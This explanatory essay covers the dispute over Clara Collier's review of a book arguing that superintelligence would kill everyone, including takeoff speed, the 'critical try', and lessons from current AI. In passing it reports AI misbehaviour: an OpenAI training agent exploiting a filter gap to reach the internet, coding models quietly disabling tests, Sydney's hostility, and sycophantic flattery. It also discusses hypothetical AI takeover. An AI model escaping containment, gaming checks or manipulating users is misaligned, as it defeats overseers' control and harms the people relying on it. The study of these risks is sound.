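# Clara Collier's "More Was Possible" and the dispute over If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

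## What the book claims and what the review says against it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of building superintelligence, meaning an AI that exceeds humans at essentially every mental task. Little, Brown published it on 16 September 2025, and it reached the *New York Times* bestseller list within weeks. Clara Collier's review, *More Was Possible* (2025), had appeared by 18 September in *Asterisk*, a magazine of the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Collier also fears superintelligence, but she argues that the book does not prove what it sets out to prove. Much of the dispute that followed was about what exactly the book was trying to show.

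Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a superintelligence. He soon grew more worried about the risks than eager for the result, and turned the institute towards preventing disaster. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Soares joined in 2014 and is its president. Collier regards Yudkowsky as the founder of the AI safety field and thinks most people in it are there because of him in one way or another. Many no longer agree with him. They hope to study and monitor AI systems as these improve and to catch the dangerous ones in time. Collier says MIRI considers this hope delusional. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper, who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, compared the ill feeling between the two camps to that between progressive and centrist Democrats.

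### The book's argument

The book's title leaves out some conditions. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Book Review*, gives the fuller claim that building superintelligence kills everyone if it happens in a world much like today's and with "anything close to current techniques". According to Max Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the book's initials), both authors think that a better-informed and more serious civilisation could and should build safe superintelligence. They do not say when or how the disaster would come. The book calls those questions "hard calls" and the outcome an "easy call".

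Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers intend, and an AI is misaligned when this has failed. The steps below follow a numbered outline of the book's argument by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, which Harms reprinted as a good statement of it. Further detail comes from AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

1. Superintelligence is possible, and sooner or later someone will build it. Chess and Go programs reached the human level and kept going, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same in everything else. Machines also have advantages that have nothing to do with cleverness. A human adult takes some twenty years to produce, while an AI can copy itself almost at once, think faster than a person and work around the clock.

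2. AIs are grown, not crafted. Engineers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. They begin with billions of random numbers, the weights, which turn an input such as a question into an output such as a sentence. An automatic procedure then nudges each weight in the direction that makes the right output likelier, and repeats this billions of times. In the end the system works, but nobody can look at the weights and tell how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

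3. Training yields goals that nobody chose. It acts on outward behaviour, and more than one inner goal can produce the same behaviour for as long as circumstances stay the same. The authors' comparison is with evolution, which favoured people who found energy-rich food and did so by giving them a taste for sugar. Once humans controlled their surroundings they invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste and provides no energy. An AI trained to win people's approval might likewise, given enough power, drug them into expressing it, or pursue something that has no connection with people at all.

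4. Almost any goal makes power useful. Whatever an AI is trying to get done, it will do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. Humans occupy the resources and hold the switch. The argument needs no malice: people clear the forests where orangutans live because they have other plans for the land. And humans would lose the contest for the same reason that they lose at chess to the program Stockfish. Nobody can foresee its moves, yet everybody can foresee who wins.

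5. There is only one chance to get it right. Engineers ordinarily learn from failure, but if alignment fails in a system strong enough to take over the world, no second attempt follows. Wildeford likens the task to asking a college graduate to build a flawless nuclear reactor on the first try.

6. Development must therefore stop, everywhere. The builder's nationality and good intentions make no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares want treaties, a halt to research that could lead to superintelligence, and international monitoring of anyone with more than eight top-end AI chips.

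This chain of steps is easy to follow, but it has gaps. Piper identified two premises that the book relies on throughout and hardly defends. The first is that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence that only answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own, although most people picture superintelligence as a much better ChatGPT. The second is that waiting for more warning signs is pointless because there have already been plenty. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the thesis unproven while three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would really defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The dispute over Collier's review is mostly about the third question, because step 5 looks very different if the years before superintelligence are full of failures that people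 can learn from.

People disagree about how much a short popular book should explain about such points. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Introduction*, the opening page of a long online supplement, that they meant the book to stand on its own and "to cover the entire core argument". Their defenders have nonetheless used the supplement to answer many objections. Collier judged the printed text, which was fair given how Yudkowsky and Soares describe the book.

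### The review's argument

Collier begins by admitting that the book is not for people like her, who have already read millions of words on the subject. She then argues that Yudkowsky and his co-author fail to follow a lesson on reasoning well that Yudkowsky taught as a young blogger. She writes that both are "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning that new evidence does not change their existing beliefs.

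Their earlier view is the one Yudkowsky set out in blog posts and on mailing lists, mostly between 2005 and 2008. It centres on the intelligence explosion, known in the field as FOOM. AIs become good at AI research and build better AIs, and each generation improves on the last more quickly, until the result far exceeds humans. In the MIRI version, as Collier tells it, a single AI ends up dominant. The process has warped whatever values its makers tried to give it, and it kills everyone because it has other uses for their atoms.

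Fast takeoff is a broader term than intelligence explosion. It means a rapid, sharp rise from below-human to above-human ability on most intellectual tasks, whatever the cause. An intelligence explosion would produce one, and so might a single lucky discovery by human engineers. The opposing view, gradualism, is that AI will improve in steps small enough for people to learn from each generation before the next arrives. Collier says that most people working on the problem hold something like this view, which is why they think their work is worth doing.

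Collier estimates that the old picture also makes up roughly the first two thirds of the new book. Since 2008, many researchers who share the worry but not the certainty have joined the field, and AI is now built on neural networks, a technology that Yudkowsky long doubted. Collier had hoped the book would explain why the MIRI view survives these changes. Instead, she complains, the authors answer objections already circulating in 2008, such as the idea that a superintelligence might keep humans as workers, trading partners or pets.

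An unchanged conclusion is not a fault in itself, since a sound argument can survive new facts. Collier's charge holds only if something since 2008 should have changed the authors' minds, or if they can no longer take some step in their argument for granted. She has to show one or the other through her more specific objections.

The objection Collier develops furthest concerns a sudden jump in AI ability. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets one shot at aligning a superintelligence. Collier thinks this follows only if the dangerous AI will be so unlike present systems that studying them teaches us nothing about it. If progress is continuous, even fairly fast, she writes, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She therefore thinks their argument requires a fast takeoff (the review first said an intelligence explosion), but she finds only two sentences on it, in the introduction.

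She also objects to how the authors use evidence from present-day AI, and calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". They cite the opacity of modern training, and a Microsoft chatbot that turned on a journalist, as signs of alien goals to come. They do not mention that developers have since made such outbursts rare, or give weight to the fact that today's models learn from human writing, which carries human values. At that point, Collier says, they fall back on what any superintelligence must be like in principle.

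Three chapters of the book tell how a fictional AI named Sable defeats humanity, a scenario that Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II* is not a prediction. Collier discusses the story only briefly in her review, granting that parts of it sound plausible and noting that a fast takeoff plays a major role in the plot. She went further in the comments under Harms's rebuttal, arguing that conquering the world takes more than raw intelligence and that the engineered biology in such stories would need long rounds of real experiments.

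*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that every current plan will fail and that everyone will die, which is much harder to show than that the plans might fail. Collier thinks that without a radical discontinuity, a jump so large that experience with earlier systems is little guide to the new one, the case for certain doom becomes a case for serious risk. That would also weaken the case for the proposed ban, which in her reading rests on "a very specific set of beliefs", including that the danger will be a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter. Both objections assume that the book's argument needs such a jump, which is the first point its defenders disputed.

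Collier disagrees with the older MIRI argument but grants that it is cogent and makes sense on its own terms. She does not think this is true of the new book, which she calls "a regression" and "significantly less coherent" than the authors' earlier writing. She thinks newcomers who want to know why Yudkowsky expects everyone to die would do better to read his old blog posts.

Some readers mistook this for complacency about AI. Collier does little in the review to prevent this, disclosing only in passing that she is among those who seriously worry about superintelligence. In the comments under Harms's rebuttal, she said more plainly that she would have accepted the book's claim if it had been that there is an "unacceptably high chance" of everyone dying. She had deliberately kept her own beliefs out of the review, but now thought this was probably a rhetorical mistake. Restating her position,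 she said that gradual progress gives humanity a real chance of survival and that the authors should have addressed this possibility properly.

### The participants

Most of the exchange took place over a few days in September 2025 on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky published much of his early work. Vaniver (2025) linked to the review there on 18 September, in a post also titled *More Was Possible*, and disputed parts of it in the comments. Harms's rebuttal appeared by 22 September, and Collier replied beneath it at length. Mowshowitz collected further responses on Substack a day later, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument resumed late in the year on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*.

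Harms and Duncan Sabien, who both work for MIRI, gave their own opinions in defending the book. Harms holds that Collier attacked an argument that isn't in the book, and Sabien said she gets "extremely basic facts" about the book wrong. Mowshowitz, who would add "probably" before "dies" in the title, said that reading her review was like watching someone argue with a phantom. In a LessWrong post called *The Title Is Reasonable*, Raymond Arnold defended the book against the charge of exaggeration.

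The philosopher Will MacAskill had also published a critical review. He and Collier both argue that the book's case depends on a sudden leap in AI ability, and that its authors have learned too little from recent AI. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MacAskill explained that he was criticizing the book's near-certainty of ruin, and that a 10% chance of ruin is a different claim. In a comment on Harms's rebuttal, Matthew Barnett argued that AIs will gradually take on control of the world, with no single system that people must align on the first try. Barnett wrote about the book again in November, with Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025).

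Jeffrey Ladish and Peter Wildeford fit neither description. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time. Ladish, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, agrees with Collier that this has turned out "quite wrong", but thinks she failed to describe the authors' view in a way they would recognise. Wildeford, whose own review Mowshowitz summarised, finds the book overconfident and warns of the downsides of shutting AI development down, but thinks Collier's attention to FOOM distracts from what the book is about.

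## Whether the argument needs a sudden jump in AI ability

Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test". Collier objects that this claim assumes a jump in AI ability large enough to make experience with today's systems useless, and that the book hardly defends this assumption.

### Two versions of the review

Collier originally put this more strongly. In passages from an earlier version that Harms copied into *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the missing premise was an intelligence explosion, which she called "a key plank of the MIRI story" and "load-bearing for everything that follows". She found the authors' failure to defend it "utterly baffling". In the text now on *Asterisk*'s site, the missing premise is fast takeoff, which she calls a key plank only of "previous iterations" of the MIRI story, and she no longer uses the phrase "load-bearing". She has also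 added that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version, denied that his arguments depend on fast takeoff, and that she disagrees.

Clara Collier wrote in the comments under Harms's rebuttal that several drafts had tried to separate FOOM, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, but she "went with the most extreme formulation, which I now agree is not accurate". She still thinks the book's scenario makes no sense without "a pretty radical discontinuity" between earlier systems and the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as a person at most mental work).

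The comment states the objection better than the corrected review does. Collier's inference depends on a break between new AI systems and earlier ones. Fast takeoff is partly about speed, and speed alone would not produce that break.

### Harms's reply

Harms went through Wildeford's outline of the book and asked whether any step requires FOOM. Harms found that the first four steps hold at any speed, except that slow progress may give people time to acquire the alignment skills they lack before AIs become dangerous. The AIs would still be just as alien and hard to read. Harms guessed that Collier thought FOOM mattered for the fifth step, that there is only one chance.

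Harms also rejects two assumptions in the review. One is that an intelligence explosion means a single dominant AI. Several systems could take off at the same time, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a story with thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed. The other is that continuous progress is slow. AI 2027, a scenario by a group of forecasters, extends current trends in AI development and arrives at an intelligence explosion that kills everyone.

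Collier had cited AI 2027 for the opposite purpose, because its AIs grow more capable over years and people get many chances to catch them. Harms does not deny that people would get these chances, but thinks developers are already noticing a steady trickle of warning signs, none blatant enough to make most developers change course.

The reply relies mainly on an analogy. Suppose astronomers discover a killer asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Humanity already has spacecraft and knows a good deal about flying them, and all of that knowledge is relevant. There is still only one attempt, because a miss would kill everyone. The number of chances depends on the consequences of failure, not on how unfamiliar the task is. Harms adds that the first dangerous AI might behave in new ways, since a weak AI has no use for schemes it cannot carry out. But Harms considers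 this hard to judge and does not rest the argument on it.

Harms then tried to make the best case for Collier's side, comparing it to a role-playing game in which the player fights weak enemies until strong enough to face the boss. Harms thinks there is some truth in this and would like the world to go very slowly for that reason. But practice on weaker systems does not provide a second attempt at handling an AI capable of taking over. If an AI tries to take over and fails, its makers learn something useful but still have no experience with one that could have succeeded.

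Harms is right that a person can know a great deal about a task and still get only one try at it. But the asteroid analogy doesn't settle whether that try will work, which depends on how good the spacecraft are by then. Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that the one try with AI will fail, and that requires a further claim, which Mowshowitz made in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that people will learn a lot from studying current AI, but that it will be "nothing like sufficient". He admitted that readers may find it hard to hold both thoughts together. He also thinks that what people now call slow progress is so fast that it amounts to one shot, and that everyone is ignoring the many warnings beforehand.

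### Whether gradual progress gives more than one chance

Collier replied that the real disagreement was probably about whether gradual progress in AI implies more than one shot. Harms had defined the "it" in the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, and she objected that this definition assumes the conclusion. She called taking over the world a "two-place function" because success depends on both the AI and the world that resists it. She expects a very wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but cannot seize control alone. The outcome in that range would depend on how people respond, both on their own and with the help of other AIs.

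Barnett went further and denied that there would be a critical try, meaning a first attempt to align an AI that could take control if the attempt failed. In comments under Harms's rebuttal, Barnett argued that no single AI would take over. Companies would release imperfect systems, watch them fail and correct the next version, as they did after Microsoft's chatbot turned on a journalist. Barnett compared this to genetically engineering humans. Each generation would be a little healthier and cleverer than the last and would hold a little more of the wealth and the important posts. The engineered people would eventually surpass everyone else at everything, but nobody could name the day on which someone built "the superhuman", and no single generation would have needed to be perfect.

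Another commenter answered that the book's argument is about the first "sufficiently critical try", not the first AGI or even the first superintelligence. The commenter defined such a try by loss of control rather than level of intelligence. Anyone who denies that such a try will ever come has to believe that, at every level of AI ability, people could contain a failure and start again. The commenter accepted that Barnett believes roughly this, and called it a fair enough reason to reject the premise.

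That position is hard to maintain, though, and Barnett's own predictions make it harder. Correcting errors release by release works only while people can withdraw a release, and Barnett expects AIs to take more and more control of the world. At some point people would lose the power to correct them, perhaps without noticing. A third commenter similarly argued that the point of no return may come long before any visible takeover, and that much stock-market value already depends on AI investment, so stopping would cost more now than it would have five years ago. Barnett argues more convincingly that the critical try has no specific date than that there is no critical try. The Second claim depends on the earlier corrections having been good enough.

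Other critics accept that there will be a critical try but dispute how much people can learn before it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did much to popularise the idea of continuous progress, made this argument three years before the book, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he accused Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejects.

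MacAskill quoted this distinction with approval and built on it. He complained that Yudkowsky and Soares skip the period that matters most, between roughly human ability and strong superintelligence. He argued that people will first have to align or control an AI slightly below the human level, then align one at the human level with the first AI's help, and then work on the next with the help of both. Each step is short, and the workforce doing the research becomes larger and more capable each time, so nobody will have to align a strong superintelligence with only today's knowledge and human labour.

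The chain allows for fast progress. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates. He puts the probability of a much larger acceleration at 10% to 20%.

Rob Bensinger, who works for MIRI, replied to MacAskill with a story about a general. A ruler feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but it eventually becomes large enough to overthrow him. The tests the general passed while a coup was hopeless are a poor guide to what he will do once one could succeed. If the ruler has somehow trained him to stop thinking about coups, that training must hold in a situation where it has never been tested.

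Bensinger also doubts that AI assistants can solve the problem. He thinks alignment needs a new and deep understanding of how AI systems work internally. He argues that an assistant too weak to reach that understanding will get stuck or be confidently wrong, while one strong enough may realise that helping is against its own interests. He compares a gentler takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

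He also doubts that anyone should count on a gradual takeoff. Christiano himself put the chance of a hard takeoff at 30% in 2018. In 2022 Christiano said that losing a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics might raise his estimate to 50%, and he later lost that bet.

Both sides have moved away from the claim Collier attacked. Bensinger says that present work is insufficient, and that the authors don't consider it irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure it is insufficient, given the help of near-human AIs and any extra time people manage to gain. The story of the general shows that early tests are unreliable, but not how unreliable they are, or whether a ruler who watched many generals over many years might get better at judging them.

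In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, identifies the same gap. He is quite sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But the people who actually build it may by then have had powerful AI for years and far more practice in getting it to behave. To defend the claim in the book's title, the authors must assume that none of these differences changes the outcome, and Shlegeris says they barely discuss this.

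Well-informed people seem to disagree widely on this, judging by the comments under Shlegeris's review. Two commenters agreed that the leading developer has only about a 25% chance of being more than a year ahead of its rivals, which limits the time it could spend on safety. One of them still thought that a modest safety effort, perhaps 5% of resources beyond what is commercially necessary, might reduce the risk of an AI takeover to about 50%. A third commenter compared the plan to going from alchemy to a moon landing, on the first try, in about three years.

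Collier was therefore wrong about which premise is missing. There could be only one critical try even without a sudden jump in ability. The prediction that everyone will fail it assumes that whatever people learn beforehand will fall short, and a jump would be the simplest reason to believe that. Yudkowsky and Soares have other reasons, chiefly that the field is immature and the race to build superintelligence is reckless, but these make failure likely, not certain. Harms granted Collier something close to this in the comments, writing that it is hard to predict what state alignment science will be in when the first superintelligence arrives.

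### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

MacAskill's chain needs time between human-level AI and superintelligence, so Yudkowsky's failed prediction about the village idiot and Einstein matters here. Ladish finds hope in the failure because people may be able to use agents that are not yet strongly superhuman for alignment research, including the study of what happens inside a model. Mowshowitz calls this time a major source of hope but expects it to last years, not decades. It may already be over in mathematics. In September 2025, Bensinger called the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, a good guess for the next advance of a size the field regularly makes, and a proof made with AI followed in November 2026. AI did spend years in the middle range, as Ladish says, but that doesn't show how long it will take to get from the best humans to something far beyond them.

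Measurements of the pace of AI progress support part of what each side says. METR, a non-profit that tests AI abilities, tracks the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete on its own, measured by how long a person would need. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), that length has been doubling about every four months, compared with about every seven months earlier. That raises yearly growth from a little over threefold to about eightfold. The growth is regular enough to plot, as Collier would expect, and it is also fast and getting faster, which was Harms's point about continuity. On either reading, as Bensinger cautions, no one can tell from a smooth curve of test results where on it a particular dangerous ability will appear.

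There is also evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. It also doesn't measure how much faster the research went. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

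One likely reason, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, is that people still have to review the code, and their reviewing has become the bottleneck. If AI takes over the reviewing too, that bottleneck will disappear. Yudkowsky and Soares could defend the idea of an intelligence explosion more easily now than when they wrote the book. But Anthropic has so far measured a rapid change that its staff could follow from month to month, not a discontinuity in Collier's sense.

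The best recent example of learning from failure comes from OpenAI. On 20 September 2026, one of its agents doing a search task in training was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the agent found a gap in the filter that controls which site names a system can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. In its safety case, the evidence-based argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

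OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes what changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

This is the process Barnett and Collier have in mind. OpenAI found that an assumption was false, stopped, and repaired the fault. But it had already been through something similar that summer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways existing tests did not catch. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. Another incident that month involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to EconoTimes'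 *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, it showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company used the time to harden its research environments, run its own attacks on them and extend its monitoring. About a month later the agent found the gap in the filter.

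OpenAI clearly learned from each of these failures, which counts against the idea that nobody can learn anything before the critical try. But it could learn from them because it remained in control throughout, so none of them was a critical try. Harms and Bensinger can fairly say that success at this stage proves little about the next. The repairs to the network also don't show whether a later model would look for another way out. OpenAI itself sees a difficulty in carrying lessons forward. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the halt, says that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". The same difficulty would arise at every link in MacAskill's chain.

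## Whether today's AI systems count as evidence

Collier's other main objection concerns what today's AI systems can show about future ones. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the failings of these systems as a warning, yet they expect little from the methods that have corrected such failings. Collier thinks this position is awkward for them. They have to discuss current AI, she writes, because the most compelling argument that extraordinarily advanced AI might exist one day is that fairly advanced AI exists already and keeps improving. But she says that this steady, predictable improvement is not part of the MIRI story, and that they think studying current AI teaches us nothing.

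Defenders of the book disputed both parts of this argument. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, one reader argued that the case for expecting superintelligence is decades older than today's AI, and that human brains prove general intelligence is possible while having known limitations that machines lack. Harms was baffled by the claim that the authors see nothing to learn from current systems, since the book is full of examples from them and calls the researchers who study their inner workings heroes. Vaniver was less sure that Collier had misread the book on this point, and thought chapter 10 does say that present AIs are too unlike a superintelligence for current work to carry over, though "insufficient" might be clearer than "irrelevant".

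It can be reasonable to count failures as evidence and discount successes. A method that can't make a weak AI behave will probably not work on a strong one, but success with a weak AI doesn't settle whether the method will keep working. Collier accepts much of this, and agrees that nobody should expect methods that worked on a small model from 2023 to work on far more capable ones. But she objects that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* never mentions that the methods exist.

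The comparison with the lock also has a limit. A door that someone left open in a hurry is no evidence about the lock, and some of today's AI failures may similarly result from haste. Another LessWrong commenter complained that pessimists take it as confirmation when an AI proves hard to steer, but don't become less pessimistic when the cause turns out to be mundane and easy to fix.

### The charge that nothing has changed since 2008

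To support her objection, Collier says that in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed engineers would design AI part by part, and he already concluded that it would end up with alien values. His reason then was that an AI improving itself into a superintelligence would undergo a sudden and extreme change of values. Engineers now grow AI by training neural networks, and he gives that training as the reason for the same conclusion. She argues that if the old reason still holds, it makes no difference how people built the earlier, weaker systems, and the chapter on growing AI is beside the point.

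Yudkowsky's main paper of that period, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (drafted in 2006, published in 2008), only partly fits this account, because it contains an early version of the argument from training. Yudkowsky retells a story, possibly a legend, about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on their photographs but failed on new ones. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

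He saw the same danger in a proposal to teach machines to recognise human happiness from faces and voices, and then to make that happiness their goal. A powerful machine might fill space with tiny pictures of smiling faces. In both cases the system appears to work in one setting and fails when the setting changes, which can happen without its values shifting during takeoff.

Soares's 2022 essay on the "sharp left turn", *A central AI alignment problem*, comes closer to what Collier describes. Soares expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to carry over to many unfamiliar fields, but its good behaviour will not. That is a sudden break, as Collier says, but it happens because the good behaviour was never deep enough to survive in new conditions, which is again a worry about training.

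Harms also rejected Collier's account of the history, writing about the value shift that "to my memory this was never the argument". As Harms remembers it, the problem was that nobody knew how to write down the right values or specify a process that would arrive at them. MIRI studied how an AI's values might drift, but Harms could not recall Yudkowsky ever treating that as the only difficulty.

Harms also quoted a recent remark that shows Yudkowsky has partly changed his mind. He used to worry about near misses, such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and honour but not about music or freedom. He now thinks that current technology is too crude to get even that close. An AI may learn roughly the right goals for the situations in its training and still pursue something very different once it has other options.

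A commenter on LessWrong described the change as a second layer of difficulty on top of the first. The first layer is mainly whether a mind that revises its own way of thinking will keep its goals. Careful enough design could solve this, and MIRI spent years looking for such designs. The second layer came with deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Training may give a network goals other than the ones it rewards, so engineers no longer choose the goals even at the start.

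The commenter added that the first problem remains and doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because people also routinely revise how they think. Either problem alone could ruin an attempt at alignment. On this account, deep learning did change MIRI's conclusion by making Yudkowsky more pessimistic.

The story about the tanks suggests that this history is a little too simple, since Yudkowsky was already worried about the second problem in 2006. The history still answers the charge that he merely attached a new reason to an old conclusion, but it does less to address Collier's broader suspicion. The one large surprise of the past two decades made him more pessimistic, and she wants to know whether any good news could have reduced his pessimism.

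The claim that Yudkowsky expected hand-built AI also needs qualifying. In his 2008 blog post *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, he criticized neural networks, but he also dismissed the traditional alternative, in which programmers write out facts and rules of logic. He wrote that such systems would never think as broadly as people do, even on "a computer the size of the moon". He hoped for a design that people could understand mathematically. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had gone further than he thought neural networks would, and he agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

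Duncan Sabien, defending MIRI on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that none of this matters to the main argument. He said Yudkowsky always thought it was hard to predict which technology would be used and only offered guesses. The main argument is that a system able to end wars or invent longevity treatments will be very hard to make safe, because building one that doesn't care about people is many orders of magnitude easier than building one that does. This would be true even if the makers understood every part of the system, and deep learning makes the task harder still.

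A forum user called Yarrow replied that nobody can show this for every imaginable kind of AI without making assumptions about how the technology works, and that Yudkowsky had not made his assumptions clear. Yarrow thinks the whole debate depends on whether deep learning resembles human thought and whether any differences are dangerous. Yarrow also claimed to remember Yudkowsky favouring rule-based AI over deep learning in Facebook discussions around 2016. After finding the old exchanges, Yarrow added a correction in January 2026 saying that important details were wrong and that readers should treat the recollections as unreliable.

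Yarrow's main point is a good one, and it doesn't depend on those recollections. Developers use a particular procedure on particular data rather than picking a mind at random. How often this produces a mind that cares about people depends on the procedure and the data, even if only a tiny share of all possible minds would care. Sabien's argument gives a reason to worry about any powerful AI, but to justify near-certainty, Yudkowsky and Soares have to discuss the methods that people actually use, as they do in the chapters on training. Barnett and colleagues complained that the book's chapter on misaligned goals cites almost no empirical research.

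*IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, another review of the book, says that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate that "brute force" neural networks would bypass their research programme. The book seems to call for more advances like logical induction, a MIRI theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The reviewer guesses that such work is marginal to today's AI. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares may be judging the difficulty of alignment partly from years spent on a version of the problem that developers no longer face.

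### Human writing and the chatbot Sydney

Collier thinks the way developers grow AI may even count against MIRI. The most capable systems learn from human-written text, which contains human values and ways of thinking. She says that when these systems have acted against people's interests, their motives have not been especially alien.

Learning from human writing doesn't by itself give a model human values, though. To predict what people will write, a model has to represent cruel people as well as kind ones, and representing a value is different from holding it. Sabien said that the book's online supplement had already dealt with Collier's point at length.

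Vaniver raised the problem of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. People once had high hopes for language models because developers built them without it. The problem has grown since the first chatbots, and developers now use reinforcement learning on all the leading models. A modern model's character therefore comes partly from imitating people and partly from pursuing rewards. Collier's argument applies to the part that comes from imitation. It gives some reason to expect more human-like goals than Yudkowsky could have expected in 2008, but how much of that human-likeness survives heavy training on rewards is an empirical question.

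The best-known example in the dispute is Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose's marriage in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a sign of how strangely AIs can turn out. Collier replies that Sydney acted like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which is hardly incomprehensible, and that developers have since dealt with the problem fairly well. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when she wrote, and she called such open hostility "vanishingly rare".

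Harms asked how Collier could know Sydney's motives. It may not have been jealous in the way a person is, and Harms doubted whether it was an agent with goals at all. The doubt is reasonable, but it applies equally to the book. If nobody can tell whether Sydney wanted anything, its outburst shows that Microsoft could not predict what its chatbot would do, but not that the chatbot had alien goals.

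Harms then misread Collier's claim that "present solutions exist". Harms denied it was well known that researchers had solved alignment for present models, and offered to bet on a survey of researchers. A commenter pointed out that Collier had claimed only that current methods work reasonably well against behaviour like Sydney's. Harms agreed and expressed regret that anger had turned into snark at that point in the rebuttal.

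Developers can make hostile chatbots rare without solving alignment. The same commenter suggested that Harms should have granted that developers had made hostility rare and then listed the ways current models still fail. Harms's rebuttal did list such failures, including the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, the users whom chatbots had drawn into delusions, and coding models that quietly disable the tests meant to check their work. None of these involves open hostility towards the user, so a low rate of hostility is not evidence that developers have these failures under control.

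### Flattery and cheating on tests

Collier gave another example of a failure with an understandable cause. She wrote that chatbots flatter their users, sometimes to the point of feeding dependency or psychosis, because flattery keeps people engaged and makes the product more profitable. In a comment on Harms's rebuttal, a MIRI employee who had spent months researching the subject replied that nobody knows whether that is the cause.

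The leading explanation among alignment researchers differs slightly from Collier's. The explanation is that chatbots learn to please instead of to help because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The MIRI employee reviewed their results, which first appeared in 2023, and found them mixed.

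The tests used a preference model, a program that learns from people's ratings to predict which answer they prefer. If the explanation is right, choosing answers this program scores highly should increase flattery. In one test, the researchers generated many answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, only one of three kinds of flattery increased. In another, they tracked a model during reinforcement learning that rewarded such scores, and two of the three kinds increased. The model already flattered people a good deal before that training began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

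These results concern models several generations old, and later events gave the explanation more support. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became widely known for flattering users in early 2025, OpenAI traced the problem partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That is close to the cause Collier named, although a company can train on approval without intending to produce flattery. The MIRI employee was right that Collier had stated a plausible explanation as a known fact.

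Researchers have also found that sycophancy is broader than early tests measured. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that previous work counted only agreement with users' stated beliefs that could be checked against the truth. It also measures social sycophancy, in which a model protects the image that users want to have of themselves. A developer's model could therefore do well on the older tests and still flatter users in ways those tests did not measure.

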